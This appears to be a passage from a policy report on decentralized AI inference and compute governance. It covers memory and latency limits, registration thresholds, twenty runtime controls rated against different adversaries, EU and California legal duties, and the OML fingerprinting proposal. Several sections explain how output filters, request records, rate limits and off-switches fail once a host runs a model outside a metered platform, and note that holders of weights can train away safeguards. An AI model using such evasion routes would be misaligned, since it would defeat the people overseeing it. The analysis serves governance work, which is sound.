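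Ansari also expects a popular design called mixture of experts to make decentralized inference easier, but it doesn't relieve the main limits for gaming PCs, which are memory and delay. Such a model uses only some of its weights for each token, which saves arithmetic. But any token might need any of the weights, so the network must still store them all. Splitting the model between layers therefore takes about as many home machines as before, and the activations that pass between them are no smaller.

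At 2.56 seconds per token, a chain of 64 gaming cards would need about three and a half hours to write a 5,000-token answer. That delay would not stop a patient person who wants one set of dangerous instructions, but it would seriously hinder an AI agent that has to write a million tokens in sequence, which would take a month.

Small data centers would do much better. The strictest proposal Rahman examined would register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, so an unregistered cluster of 16 could hold a one-terabyte model. Rahman therefore recommends thresholds for memory as well as computing power, along with chip tracking, forensic accounting and whistleblower protection.

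A decentralized network could weaken even a memory threshold. Each row below describes a way to hold the same model on 16 H100s, assuming a 10-millisecond delay between sites and ignoring computing time.

| Sites | Memory at each site | Delay per token | Most tokens a second for one user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,280 GB | none | set by the chips |
| 2 | 640 GB | 20 ms | 50 |
| 4 | 320 GB | 40 ms | 25 |
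| 16 | 80 GB | 160 ms | 6 |

Four sites with four chips each would still be fast enough for chat, and a rule that covered them would also cover a great many ordinary laboratories and small firms. Scattered inference harms compute governance most in this way. The likely hosts are professionals with small clusters of data-center chips, who are far fewer than the owners of gaming PCs, so tracking those chips from the factory is a more promising response than searching for the networks.

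### Controls on a running model

In addition to rules on chips, a government or company can control the model while it runs. Ansari identifies twenty ways to do this. Six monitor use, seven verify what a system reports about itself, and seven enforce limits. Fifteen rely on products that major providers already sell.

Ansari then rates how well each of the twenty would hold up against different adversaries, including the "deployer", whoever runs the model for users. Against a deployer with a state's resources, Ansari rates seventeen inadequate and none adequate. Sealed hardware, cryptographic signatures on the actions a model takes, and rate limits keep partial value. These ratings are one person's judgment. A second rater checked seven of the twenty readiness ratings and agreed exactly on five, but nobody rechecked the adversary ratings.

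Ansari rates all seven enforcement tools as adequate against a deployer with few resources. These ratings are probably too favorable to a decentralized network. Ansari says the tools fail against states mainly because a state can run the model on its own machines, outside the platform that meters and filters requests. A hobbyist with a readable copy of the weights can do that too.

Much depends on whether the developer still receives each request before it goes to the network. The last two columns below apply Ansari's controls to each case.

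| Control | Ansari's rating for today's large providers | Developer handles every request | Nobody owns the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer identity and request records | Deployable | Works | Nobody collects them |
| Output filters | Deployable | Work on the developer's own servers | Any host can remove them |
| Rate limits | Deployable | Work | One person can open many accounts |
| Off-switch | Deployable | Works while the weights are secret | Nobody can use it |
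| Limits on where the model runs | Deployable | Need chips that prove their location | Each host decides |
| Attested sealed hardware | Two to three years away | Helps, but owners can attack it | Can protect prompts, but no one sets the approved code |

Ansari finds that cloud platforms and marketplaces can use more of these controls than governments, treaties or voluntary industry agreements can, because every request passes through them. The same is true of a decentralized network with a single entrance, which gives a regulator one place to act as long as no operator has the weights and can open another entrance.

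### Who answers for the model

The developer has the clearest legal duties. In the EU, a general-purpose model trained with more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations is presumed by default to pose a systemic risk. Articles 51 and 55 of the AI Act require its provider to evaluate it and test it against misuse. Article 55 also requires adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, which would be hard to demonstrate if the infrastructure were thousands of strangers' computers. According to legal research that Ansari cites, the Act also applies to models used only inside a company, with narrow exceptions.

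The United States has no comparable federal rule. An executive order that required developers to report large training runs lasted from October 2023 to January 2025. California's SB 53 covers developers that train with more than $10^{26}$ operations. It requires transparency and incident reports, with penalties of up to $1 million. Large developers must also publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorized transfer, and one that described a permissionless network would very likely face questions.

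The hosts' position is much less certain. Ansari found no obligation attached to inference in the EU's threshold, the former federal order or Britain's emerging code, and cites research concluding that the EU Act leaves responsibility for harm at the deployment stage largely unresolved. A host with one shard cannot tell whether a request is harmful, so blaming it for an answer would make little sense. Holding it responsible for copying the shard would be reasonable, but such a rule would be hard to enforce. A regulator also has little power over hosts abroad.

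Some designers accept that someone has to be accountable. *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (2026), which proposes a peer-to-peer inference network, criticizes handing over every role at once, as Bitcoin did. In its first stage, one operator admits independent GPU owners, sends them only jobs that customers have agreed to make public, and is responsible for delivery and payment. Later stages transfer record-keeping, judging work and releasing payments to the network. Regulators could hold the operator responsible at first, but less and less as the network took over its roles.

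### The case for spreading access

Supporters of these networks worry instead that a few companies will control AI. Long compares this to Standard Oil. The price of kerosene fell from 26 cents a gallon to 5 over thirty years, and the company still gained a monopoly, so cheap AI would not prevent one either. The debate at Anthropic and OpenAI gives this worry some force, because a few companies are deciding who may use the strongest models.

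In *OML*, Cheng, Contente and colleagues object that a closed service can filter a customer's input, alter the output or swap the model, and the customer has no control over this. Releasing the model openly solves this problem, but the owner can no longer earn from it or restrict unsafe uses. The paper proposes models that anyone can download but that work well only on requests the owner has authorized.

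Cheng and colleagues' working version falls well short of that. The owner trains secret questions and answers into each copy, and the host puts up a deposit. Checkers pose as customers and ask the secret questions to catch hosts who run the model without permission. Cheng and colleagues call this "next-day security" because it punishes violations after they happen. That may be enough to recover unpaid fees, but it comes too late to prevent the harm from a dangerous answer. The checkers also can't question a host who uses the model in private.

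A network that really kept its weights secret would still be safer than open release. Ansari cites research showing that people who have a model's weights can train away its safeguards. Users who couldn't extract the weights couldn't do this, and an owner who kept control could correct or withdraw the model. A developer that would otherwise publish its weights would lose no safety by trying such a network first, since a leak would only release what it already planned to publish. Moving weights out of guarded data centers and onto such a network, however, would add risk.

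Such a network might not attract the companies that the House committees worry about. The committees found that customization was one reason these companies choose Chinese models, along with price and near-frontier performance. A company that never receives a model's weights has much less freedom to customize it.

Supporters' aims also conflict. Long promises "universal guaranteed access to frontier-scale models", while Cheng and colleagues want owners to be able to refuse unsafe uses. A developer that keeps the right to refuse still has the power Long objects to, and is only renting more machines. Giving up that right would also mean losing its filters and its off-switch. For models that are safe to share, decentralized networks can avoid this choice by serving open weights, as they already do.
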